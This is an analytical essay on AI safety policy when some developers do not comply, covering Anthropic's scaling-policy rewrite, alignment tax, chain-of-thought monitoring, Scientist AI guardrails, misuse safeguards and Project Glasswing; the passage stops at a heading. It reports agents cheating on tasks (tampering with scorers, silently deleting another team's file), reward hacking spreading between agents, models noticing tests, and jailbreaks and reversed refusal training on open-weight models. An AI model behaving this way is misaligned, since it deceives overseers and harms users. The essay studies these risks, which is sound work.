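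Critics first charge that Anthropic broke a promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. The reply that the promise was always conditional is only partly convincing. The second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was passing or about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic did not claim that this had happened. It removed the commitment in advance under its general right to revise the policy, and few readers would have understood that right as part of the promise. Williams and Freund also fault Anthropic for failing to correct the impression that the commitment was binding.

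The second charge concerns signalling. A sacrifice is good evidence of what someone believes, since a person who did not believe it would be unlikely to make the sacrifice. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic had paused, other companies and governments would have had a credible sign that the danger was serious. They do not expect a report that calls the risk unacceptably high to have the same effect if the company goes ahead anyway.

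Third, other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, may treat the rewrite as permission to weaken their own policies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competitors copy Anthropic's responsible practices, partly because job candidates tell them that they chose Anthropic for those practices. If so, competitors may also copy Anthropic when it weakens its policies. However, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both published competitor clauses a year before the rewrite, so their policies already gave them a justification. The danger is greater for companies whose frameworks still contain a firm promise to halt.

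Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to the new policy, but they changed their minds while studying it. They came to think that Anthropic had had three options: keep the commitment, pause and fall behind; keep the commitment and use the escape clause when the time came; or drop the commitment openly and offer something else. They think the third is the best. They consider the Risk Reports and the Roadmap valuable, partly because the reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

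They still object that Anthropic mostly evaluates its own work, and that it could have made easy commitments without waiting for anyone, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before deploying very capable models. They also argue that if Anthropic really believes the problem is one of collective action, it should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei has since published an outline of a federal law that would include mandatory testing and limits on how fast AI can improve itself, which partly addresses this last complaint.

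Williams and Freund's verdict seems right about honesty but too generous about the alternatives. Anthropic could have published Risk Reports and a Roadmap while keeping a narrower promise to pause, such as one covering only the safeguards in its own list of plans. They note that it is now unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to put those safeguards in place.

Criticism grew in November 2026. Shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement that the company was not a safe AI lab (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The organisers cited the February decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause, among other things, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The signers ranged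 from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they probably did not all object to the same thing.

Anthropic later slowed down on its own. In February, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* had reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both recently suggested that no single AI company could slow down without regulators' involvement. In October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted the company's prospectus as saying that it would not slow the frontier unless the whole industry did. But on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that the company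 will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

The delay shows that a company can take a costly precaution without promising it in advance. Other developers can also infer something from it about how seriously Anthropic takes the danger, although perhaps less than it seems, because Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. Other news may have contributed to the rise, but investors evidently did not regard a six-week delay as a disaster.

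A voluntary delay gives outsiders less to plan around than a rule. They could not have predicted this one from Appendix A, and they cannot tell from it whether Anthropic would wait six months if necessary. Amodei also announced that, for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He wants the law to require everyone to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary wait is therefore about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

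### Defection, lag and partial adoption

The table compares what happens to a company's own safeguards under each policy when a rival fails to comply.

| Policy | Rival skips the safeguards | Rival is still catching up | Rival adopts a weaker version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1 | Stay, except in an extreme emergency | Stay | Stay |
| Anthropic, version 2 | May fall | May fall once the rival is about to pass a threshold | May fall if the rival's are not equivalent |
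| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Basic plans stay, but the careful-competitors commitment lapses | Extra delay only while the lead is clear | Depends on whether Anthropic finds the rival's case strong |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May fall, but must remain stronger than the rival's | Stay until the rival has a high-risk system | May fall if the rival's are not comparable |

A defector can raise the total risk much more if other developers respond by loosening their own safeguards. In the five-developer example, the total risk with one defector stays at 23.2% if the other four keep their safeguards in place, as they would under the first version of Anthropic's framework. If all four use an exception like the one in the second version and loosen their safeguards until each has a 5% risk, the total rises to 34.8%. If they loosen them until each is as risky as the defector, the total reaches 67.2%.

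OpenAI's second condition should prevent that if the company applies it honestly. If one developer went from 1% to 5%, the total would rise from 23.2% to 26.3%, which is a meaningful increase by most standards.

These figures do not account for the race between developers, in which a long pause by a careful company can backfire. The first version was the most likely to cause such a pause, and the two later versions reduce that danger by giving up some of the protection.

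A rival that trails Anthropic can weaken Anthropic's current commitments even before the rival has a dangerous model. If the rival will "soon" have a highly capable model, Anthropic no longer has a clear lead. If the rival's safeguards are also poor, the careful-competitors clause lapses too. OpenAI's safeguards would hold until the rival actually had a high-risk system, so the public would get the full benefit of the rival's lag.

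The wording matters most when rivals adopt only some protections. Under Anthropic's second version, a rival with nine-tenths of its protection was arguably not equivalent, so even a small shortfall could open the exception. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has to decide whether such a rival can make a strong argument for safety. It must match the rival's protection only if it decides that the rival can, so judging competitors harshly reduces its own obligations. The matching clause doesn't have this problem, because a rival that is careless about almost everything but unusually good at catching employees who try to steal a model still sets a standard that Anthropic has to meet on insider theft.

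## Alignment methods and safer designs that every developer would have to choose

A company has little reason to wait for its rivals to adopt a safeguard before doing so itself if the safeguard has no downsides for the company. Many researchers therefore hope for a technical solution, such as a training method that reliably gives AI systems the goals their developers intend. They call this "solving alignment", which suggests that the problem ends when somebody finds a method that works.

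Making advanced AI safe takes more than one team finding an alignment method that works. That team must also share the method, although AI companies keep many of their training methods secret. Other developers must be able to apply it to their own models, which may be designed differently or built on a much smaller budget. Each developer must then choose to use it on every model capable enough to be dangerous, including those it keeps for internal use.

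### What the alignment tax consists of

In his 2019 talk *Current Work in AI Alignment*, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, explained what decides whether developers use an alignment method. He described the alignment tax as what a developer gives up by building an aligned AI system instead of the one it could build if it ignored alignment. At best the tax is zero, and no developer has a reason to ignore alignment. At worst nobody knows how to build an aligned version, so a developer that insisted on one would have to do without the system.

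According to Christiano, technical researchers can reduce the alignment tax, and other people can make developers more willing to accept it, for example by getting them all to agree to do so. "Solving alignment" usually refers to reducing the tax, but unless researchers reduce it to zero, it is still necessary to make developers more willing to accept it.

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into lost performance, development costs and delay in his 2022 post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A rich company can absorb a fixed development cost fairly easily. Worse performance is harder to absorb because customers notice it every time they use the model, and a delay of a few months could let competitors catch up with the leading developer.

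Researchers have measured parts of the alignment tax, and for some methods it is negative. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 to give answers that people rated highly. The main training steps took less than 2% of the computing power used to train the original GPT-3. Raters preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of an ordinary GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. The trained models did worse on some standard tests of reading and translation, but mixing in some of the original training data greatly reduced this decline.

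The tax also depends on the model. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that similar training made small models worse at many tasks but large ones slightly better at some. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues trained reasoning models to respond more safely to harmful requests and found that they became less accurate on reasoning problems. None of these experiments measures the tax on a method that would keep a far more capable system aligned, because nobody has such a method yet.

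### Why some methods spread without an agreement

Training on human ratings spread through the industry within a few years without a treaty or a pledge. It turned text-completion programs into assistants people would pay for, so a company that refused to use it would mainly have hurt itself.

We can write this as an inequality. Let *v* be what a measure adds to a company's profits, which is negative if the measure makes the product worse or later. Let *r* be how much the measure lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and *L* what the company itself would lose in one. A company that cared only about profit would adopt the measure if:

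v + r × L > 0

For the world as a whole, *L* should be everybody's losses. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion, while the company is worth $500 billion and can lose no more than that. If the measure lowers the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, that reduction is worth $10 billion to the world but only $500 million to the company. If the measure would also cost the company $2 billion in sales, the company will decline it, even though the benefit to the world is five times the cost. If the measure increases sales instead, the company will adopt it even without considering catastrophes.

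A start-up worth $5 billion would value the same reduction in risk at only $5 million. Small followers may therefore refuse measures that a large leader would accept, even if both are equally selfish and well informed. But founders care about more than their shares, and a bad enough catastrophe would kill them too, so they may accept a higher tax than this calculation suggests.

The inequality also explains why companies may adopt only the part of a method that customers can see. A company quickly loses business if its model insults people or ignores instructions. But if the model behaves well in ordinary use and would act against its makers only in rare circumstances, the company may lose no business until those circumstances arise. An auditor reading about a new alignment method should therefore look for what the developer that cares least about safety would give up by adopting it, because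 that developer is the most likely to leave it out.

### How much models differ in practice

One alignment failure that outsiders can measure is cheating by AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios.

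Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. The table gives the rates from Gray Swan and Faisal.

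| Models | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) names Nvidia, Zhipu and Moonshot as the makers of the open-weight models that did badly. Other developers either have not done whatever OpenAI and Anthropic did to achieve their low rates, or have done it with less success.

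The figures do not show why the models differ. The ranking does not cleanly separate compliers from defectors, because Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8% under a single company safety framework. The newer models may have had better training, or Google may have put more effort into its larger models than into the cheaper Flash line. Some models might also behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. To isolate the cause, researchers would have to train the same model with and without a particular method, which outsiders cannot do with a company's best models.

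The small differences between the top-ranked models may also be partly chance, since Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The ranking also changes in other tests. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions in the material they read. All five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. A low score in Gray Swan's scenarios is therefore weak evidence that a model would behave well elsewhere.

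A developer's success may also depend on which other agents its agents work with. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, using six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did if the cheat had been accepted. Labelling the cheat as rejected did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

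If cheating spreads in the same way between models from different companies, a careful developer's agent could pick it up from a careless developer's agent while they work on a shared project. Testing the careful developer's agent alone would then make it look safer than it is in mixed teams, and the developer would lose part of the benefit of its safety work.

### Keeping written reasoning readable

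Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A developer can have a second AI read this reasoning and flag any sign that the model intends to misbehave. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call this a unique but possibly fragile opportunity and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

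Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why the method works. First, most current models need their written reasoning as working memory on hard problems, much as a person needs paper for long multiplication, so reasoning that takes many steps has to pass through the text at some point. Second, models tend to write down their reasoning on easier problems even when they could do without it. The first reason is stronger, and Korbak and colleagues think it would apply to many of the most serious kinds of misbehaviour, such as sabotage, because they would take enough planning.

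Developers often reward a model only for its final answer, which leaves it free to reason in whatever way helps. Some models have written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning before doing so. If a developer also rewards reasoning that looks good, that reasoning may become a less faithful record of how the model decides. Many people therefore favour a norm against training the reasoning to look good.

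Korbak and colleagues ask developers only to create tests of how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They accept that a developer might give up a little readability for a large improvement in alignment, and warn that a firm commitment to today's kind of reasoning could rule out better safety methods.

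Each developer has to follow the norm for its own models, and can do so without waiting for the others. A developer that adopts it alone can still catch its models misbehaving, learn early that a model has goals it should not have, and notice when a test is broken or a model has realised that it is being tested. Some of this has commercial value, since a readable record helps engineers find out why an agent failed. However, the benefits are limited to the adopter's own models, and benign-looking reasoning is only weak evidence of safety on tasks that a model can do without writing anything down.

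The tax is small for now, because companies can follow the norm mainly by leaving the model's reasoning alone, but it could rise quickly. Longer reasoning costs more to run, so a company may reward shorter reasoning, and the model may then skip steps that a monitor needs. A company that shows the reasoning to customers may want it to look respectable, to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits. For this reason, Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation about showing it to users.

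A new design that reasons in internal numbers instead of words would most tempt developers to give up readable reasoning. If it were much faster or more capable, a developer that kept to readable reasoning would sell a worse product.

Some developers may make their models' reasoning unreadable without meaning to. Training that rewards only correct answers can make the reasoning text drift away from ordinary language as developers do more of it. Such a developer is a noncomplier only if the term includes unintentional failures, and it could remain one for some time if it never measured readability.

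Outsiders would find it hard to check compliance. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers an inexpensive method in which an ordinary language model rates how legible a model's reasoning is and how fully it covers the steps to the answer. Outsiders could use it on any model whose reasoning they can see. But a high score would not prove that the developer had not trained the model to make its reasoning look good, because such training may also produce very legible text.

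The norm of using readable designs holds up fairly well when a developer defects, because the defector loses the ability to monitor its own models but doesn't weaken anyone else's monitoring. It holds up less well when a developer that is behind tries to catch up. If that developer succeeded by using an unreadable design, every leader that kept the norm would be at a disadvantage it had not expected, and the norm might collapse within one generation of models.

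Partial adoption is the least predictable case. Researchers do not yet know how much pressure on the reasoning is harmless, so a company that applied only a little pressure might keep nearly all of the benefit or lose most of it. The norm is therefore worth one company adopting today, but a plan should not rely on it to oversee every developer's models in five years.

### Scientist AI as a replacement for agents

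Some researchers want to replace autonomous agents with a design that is safer from the start. One of the best-known proposals comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that he launched LawZero, the Montreal organisation building his proposed system, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that most risks of humans losing control of an AI system arise only if the system combines intelligence, goals, and ways to act on the world. The paper proposes an alternative, Scientist AI, that would be highly intelligent but have no goals of its own. Its only action would be to estimate how likely an answer is to be true.

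The system has two parts. The first, a *world model*, generates theories that could explain the data and gives more weight to those that are simpler or fit the data better. Each extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its starting weight, so a theory that needed ten extra bits to include a hidden agenda would start with 1/1,024 of the weight of the same theory without one. The second part, an *inference machine*, answers questions by combining the predictions of all the theories according to their weights.

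Scientist AI favours caution because it averages the estimates of competing theories by weight. Suppose a theory with 70% of the weight puts the chance that an action would cause serious harm at 1%, while a rival theory with 30% of the weight puts it at 40%. A system that used only the leading theory would report 1%, whereas Scientist AI would report 12.7%.

In principle, every question has one correct probability given the data and the starting weights, so the system cannot choose an answer for its effect on the reader. A real neural network would only approximate that probability, but Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to make it more accurate and safer. They think current systems, by contrast, become more prone to deception as companies train them with more computing power.

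LawZero's later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), formalizes the safety argument. It also notes that the guarantees cover only the predictor and do not stop anyone from using it as part of an agent.

The proposal needs nearly universal compliance if it is to replace agents. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that competition between companies and between countries favours ever more autonomous systems, and write that "the only solution to such tragic 'games' is global coordination". They hope that coordination will be easier if people can get many of the benefits of AI without agents. This is a reason to expect more compliance, especially in science, where a predictor could suggest which experiment would best distinguish between two theories of a disease, and human researchers could carry it out.

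It is weaker in the rest of the economy. Customers buy agents to avoid doing the work themselves, and a system that only answers questions leaves that work to them. A company that gave up agents would lose that whole market to its rivals, which is close to Christiano's worst case.

### Scientist AI alongside other people's agents

Bengio and colleagues expect that some developers will build agents anyway, so they also propose Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the chance that the action would violate at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and blocks the action if that chance is above a set limit. *AI Safety* (2026), a later paper, gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Scientist AI would first forecast the likely consequences. The paper recommends combining this forecast with independent verification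 and other controls.

This version has a much lower tax because the company keeps its agent. The tax comes only from running the checks and losing the good actions that the guardrail wrongly blocks. It still isn't negligible. Bengio and colleagues say that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so that the AI can't get around it. If checking an action took as much computing power as proposing it, the running cost would double.

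The agent's developer or someone else would still have to install the guardrail. A bank that bought agents could put one between them and its own accounts without the developer's help. That would protect the bank from those agents even if their developer was careless. It would not help against an attacker's agent that had no guardrail, unless the attacker had to go through a system the bank controlled.

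Falling behind is a bigger problem for the guardrail than defection, because the safe system may be less advanced than the agents it guards. LawZero started with $40 million, which is tiny by the standards of frontier AI companies. If its best predictor were a year behind the leading agents, it would not meet its inventors' requirement that a guardrail be at least as capable as the agent it guards. A frontier company could train a stronger predictor, but it would have to divert computing power from the agents it sells.

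Bengio and colleagues plan to first adapt existing language models into guardrails, which can be ready sooner, and later train a full Scientist AI from scratch. The early version would have weaker guarantees because it would start from a model trained to imitate people.

The third proposed use for Scientist AI is as a research tool to help people find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, and how. People could trust its advice more than that of an agent that might have aims of its own. One reason to build a safe superintelligent agent would be to defend humanity against a rogue system, since treaties and regulations "cannot remove" that risk entirely. This part of the proposal explicitly plans for defectors, but the defensive agent would have to be ready before a rogue system became too powerful to stop, even though its builders would have taken the slower and more careful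 route.

The research tool might also help careless developers. A system that speeds up science would be useful to a company building ordinary agents, even if that company didn't use it as a guardrail. LawZero could limit this by restricting access, but it would then reach fewer of the developers it wants to persuade.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) also urges employees of those companies who put safety first to leave. If they joined projects like LawZero, the safe design might catch up sooner. But they are probably also the employees most likely to persuade their company to install a guardrail, so their departure could make it less willing to comply.

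The guardrail for agents is much more useful under partial adoption than the replacement for them. If half of all agents had guardrails, those agents would probably cause fewer accidents, and their developers would learn how often the guardrails were wrong. But if half of all developers gave up agents, the other half could still cause a loss of control. Customers who wanted agents would also move to the developers still selling them, giving those developers more money to build the next generation.

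### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, proposed a related approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Where Scientist AI limits the kind of system that developers build, this approach asks for a strong, checkable argument that a particular system is safe. The argument has three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
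- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

For an AI that controls an insulin pump, the world model would describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise. The specification might require that the chance of dangerously low blood sugar stay below one in a million a year. The verifier would have to show that the controller meets this limit for every patient the model covers. Trials alone could not show this, however many were run.

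The guarantee is only as good as the world model and the definition of harm. If the world model for an insulin pump omits a common medicine that changes how insulin works, the patient may be harmed even if the proof is flawless. AI that gets better at writing proofs should make verification easier, but people still have to describe the relevant part of the world and decide what counts as harm. That is feasible for an insulin pump but extremely hard for a general-purpose agent that can write software, send messages and hire people.

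The world model can also contain a hidden assumption about other developers. Suppose a company uses a model of the weather, demand and equipment failures to prove that its AI will keep a city's power grid running. The proof doesn't cover an attack on the grid by a rival's agent. To cover that case, the world model would have to include attackers and assume some limit on what they can do. An auditor should look for that limit, because a more capable agent from a careless developer could exceed it, and the proof would then no longer apply to the real grid.

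A proof for one developer's system does not oblige rivals to seek proofs for theirs. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the proposal, had already suggested a way to deal with this in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), using computer chips that would run a program only if it came with a proof that it met certain requirements. If all powerful chips worked this way, a defector could not run an unverified model on them.

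The chips would be a way to enforce the compliance that the proposal otherwise assumes, so the questions about an inspectorate apply here too. Who would set the requirements, and what would happen to the powerful chips already in use? If one country made chips without the restriction, developers who wanted to avoid it could buy them there.

Bengio and colleagues mention a more modest role, in which a simpler AI that is guaranteed to stay within narrower limits could take over when a guardrail rejects an agent's proposed action. A developer could do this for one product without anyone else's cooperation.

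The approach is a poor standard for the most capable general agents under both defection and lag. One unverified agent could still cause a catastrophe. Verification also takes time, and a new version of a system may need a new proof. If modelling and proof added a year to each release, a company with a 93-day lead would fall behind a competitor that skipped them, and fewer people would then use the verified systems.

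The approach does much better when developers apply it to particular products. A verified insulin pump is safer for its users whatever other companies do. Developers could also use AI to verify the software that runs banks, hospitals and power grids. Each verified program would leave fewer flaws for AI agents to exploit, including agents from developers who verify nothing.

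## Misuse safeguards when less protected models follow

An aligned model that does what its user asks can still help a criminal. Developers have four main safeguards against this. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run *classifiers* (separate programs that scan requests and answers), limit the riskiest abilities to vetted users, and protect the model's weights from theft.

Misuse safeguards can stop people from getting dangerous help from one company's models, but attackers can turn to any comparable model that lacks them. One company's safeguards therefore mainly delay misuse until such a model appears.

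### What the time is worth

Suppose a leading company's model becomes able to help novices shut down power stations, and its safeguards work perfectly. Nine months later, a trailing developer releases an equally capable model with no safeguards.

If a less protected model follows nine months after the leader's, power companies that start work when the leader's model is released have nine months to protect themselves. If they need only six, they finish before the follower's model arrives, and attackers never get an opening. Without the leader's safeguards, attackers would have had six months. If the work takes 15 months, attackers have an opening from month 9 to month 15, rather than for all 15 months.

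In general, the safeguard shortens the exposed period by the follower's lag or the time the defence takes, whichever is shorter. The table also includes some less favourable compliance patterns.

| What happens | Exposed period if the defence takes 6 months | Exposed period if it takes 15 months |
|---|---|---|
| The leader uses no safeguards | 6 months | 15 months |
| The leader guards its model, and an unprotected one follows in month 9 | None | 6 months |
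| The same, but the follower waits an extra month | None | 5 months |
| A second company releases a poorly protected model in month 3 | 3 months | 12 months |
| A thief steals the leader's weights in month 1 | 5 months | 14 months |
| Nobody starts on the defence until month 9 | 6 months | 15 months |

In the last row, the safeguard delays the period of danger by nine months but does not shorten it. A proposal for misuse safeguards is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who will use the delay and for what.

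Real safeguards also let some dangerous requests through. If a classifier stops 80% of them and each attempt is independent, someone who tries five times has a 67% chance of getting through at least once. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) describes a rather careless hacker who used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. The models flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren attributes this to the fact that legitimate security work and criminal hacking look the same unless you know what the user intends. This supports vetting users, since a classifier can assess only the request.

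Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking by comparing them with older closed models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found a four-month lag for one of the same models. If a defence takes six months to put in place, a four-month lag gives attackers two months to act before it is ready, while a seven-month lag gives them no time.

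### Safeguards for open-weight models

Most of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model on its own computers, so they stop working once it publishes the weights. Refusal training stays in the downloaded copies, but AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often reverse it easily.

Safeguards on recent open-weight models have done little even before anyone tried to remove them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never past those of protected Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. But the research group Epoch AI also met no refusals from Zhipu or any other company hosting the model when it used GLM-5.3 to attack a web browser in an experiment.

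A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering out text that might help someone make a biological weapon, then training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining text. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on such text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training had withstood. The filtering did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities.

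The filtered models did better than the alternatives against every attack but one. Harmless changes, such as further training on encyclopaedia articles, did not restore the filtered knowledge. The same training weakened *circuit breaking*, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful material. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave stronger protection than either alone.

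However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it, for example through a search tool. Filtering also removes knowledge that doctors and biology students need, and it works better against some dangers than others. A developer can leave papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data, but a model good enough at ordinary programming will probably also be good at finding flaws in programs.

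Filtering also needs wide compliance. Developers have to decide before training whether to filter their data. If one open-weight developer does and another with an equally capable model does not, attackers will download the unfiltered model. Filtering still helps if the second developer is months behind, because it delays the arrival of an unprotected model.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between the best models and widely available ones an *adaptation buffer*. During this limited period, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking chips, securing model weights and building in safeguards.

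Toner objects that the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, even though the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive to train. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Helping a novice to make smallpox takes a fixed level of ability, so a ban would have to cover more and more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land would be a suspect because of the traces in their soil. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* similarly argues that nuclear controls were somewhat enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

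GPT-3 illustrates the fall in cost. According to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), training it took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay wide availability, as companies already do when they keep their best models private. Restricting access may also slow followers down if they learn from the leader's model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the American science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing this to Anthropic through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. The other way is to forecast dangerous abilities sooner. If power companies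 in the worked example had started three months before month 0, the 15-month defence would have been ready in month 12, halving the exposed period.

Bernardi and colleagues discuss what to do in that time. They divide adaptation into *avoidance*, which makes a harmful use of AI harder or riskier to attempt; *defence*, which stops an attempt from succeeding; and *remedy*, which limits the damage if it succeeds. Against attacks on a power grid, countries could agree to track down and prosecute attackers, grid operators could use AI to find and patch software flaws, and hospitals could install backup generators. For biological threats, Toner suggests measures such as stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses.

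Adaptation also depends on compliance, but by people other than AI developers. A hospital that installs a generator protects its patients whatever other hospitals do, so partial compliance brings partial benefits. Partial compliance helps less with screening orders for synthetic DNA, because a terrorist can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. An auditor should therefore test each defence in the same way as the safeguard that gave people time to build it. The auditor also needs to know how long the defence will take to put in place. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes ways of measuring how prepared a society is, which could improve that estimate.

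Toner does not think the strategy is sure to work. The buffer could be too short, or several new threats could arrive at once. The strategy also offers much less protection against a loss of control over AI, because people have long experience adapting to dangerous tools but none dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic used this strategy on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Fasano and colleagues describe it as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave it to organisations that maintain important software so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

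Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and says that more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. On the day of the announcement, the independent programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed with the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

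In mid-May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported outside tests suggesting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Anthropic's model at finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-5.5-Cyber also had safeguards, so its arrival did not end the head start. Anthropic's public release on 9 June did not end it either. Schenck (2026), in *Anthropic's too-scary-to-release AI hacking tool is actually coming out*, explains that the public version, Claude Fable 5, had safeguards against hacking, while security researchers got the less restricted Mythos 5.

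In July, open-weight models still seemed well behind closed ones. A joint British and American government evaluation, described in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 on 41 real software flaws. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which was running code of its own choosing. The best closed models, with their safeguards switched off, did so on an average of 20 flaws.

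On 14 August, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company considered the model so capable at hacking that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. Zhipu also planned to give selected partners early access and to reserve the model's most sensitive functions for verified users. Baptista and Chen quote an observer who believed no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights.

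Zhipu, a partial adopter, published the weights in late August, a little under five months after Anthropic's announcement. Its delay lengthened the head start by about a tenth, but it could not verify users who ran the weights on their own machines.

Whether the head start ended then depends on how similar the two models are. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". But Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from August, that means the closed models of January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. By that measure, attackers still had no open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview, although they had a model good enough to do damage.

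### Whether the head start worked

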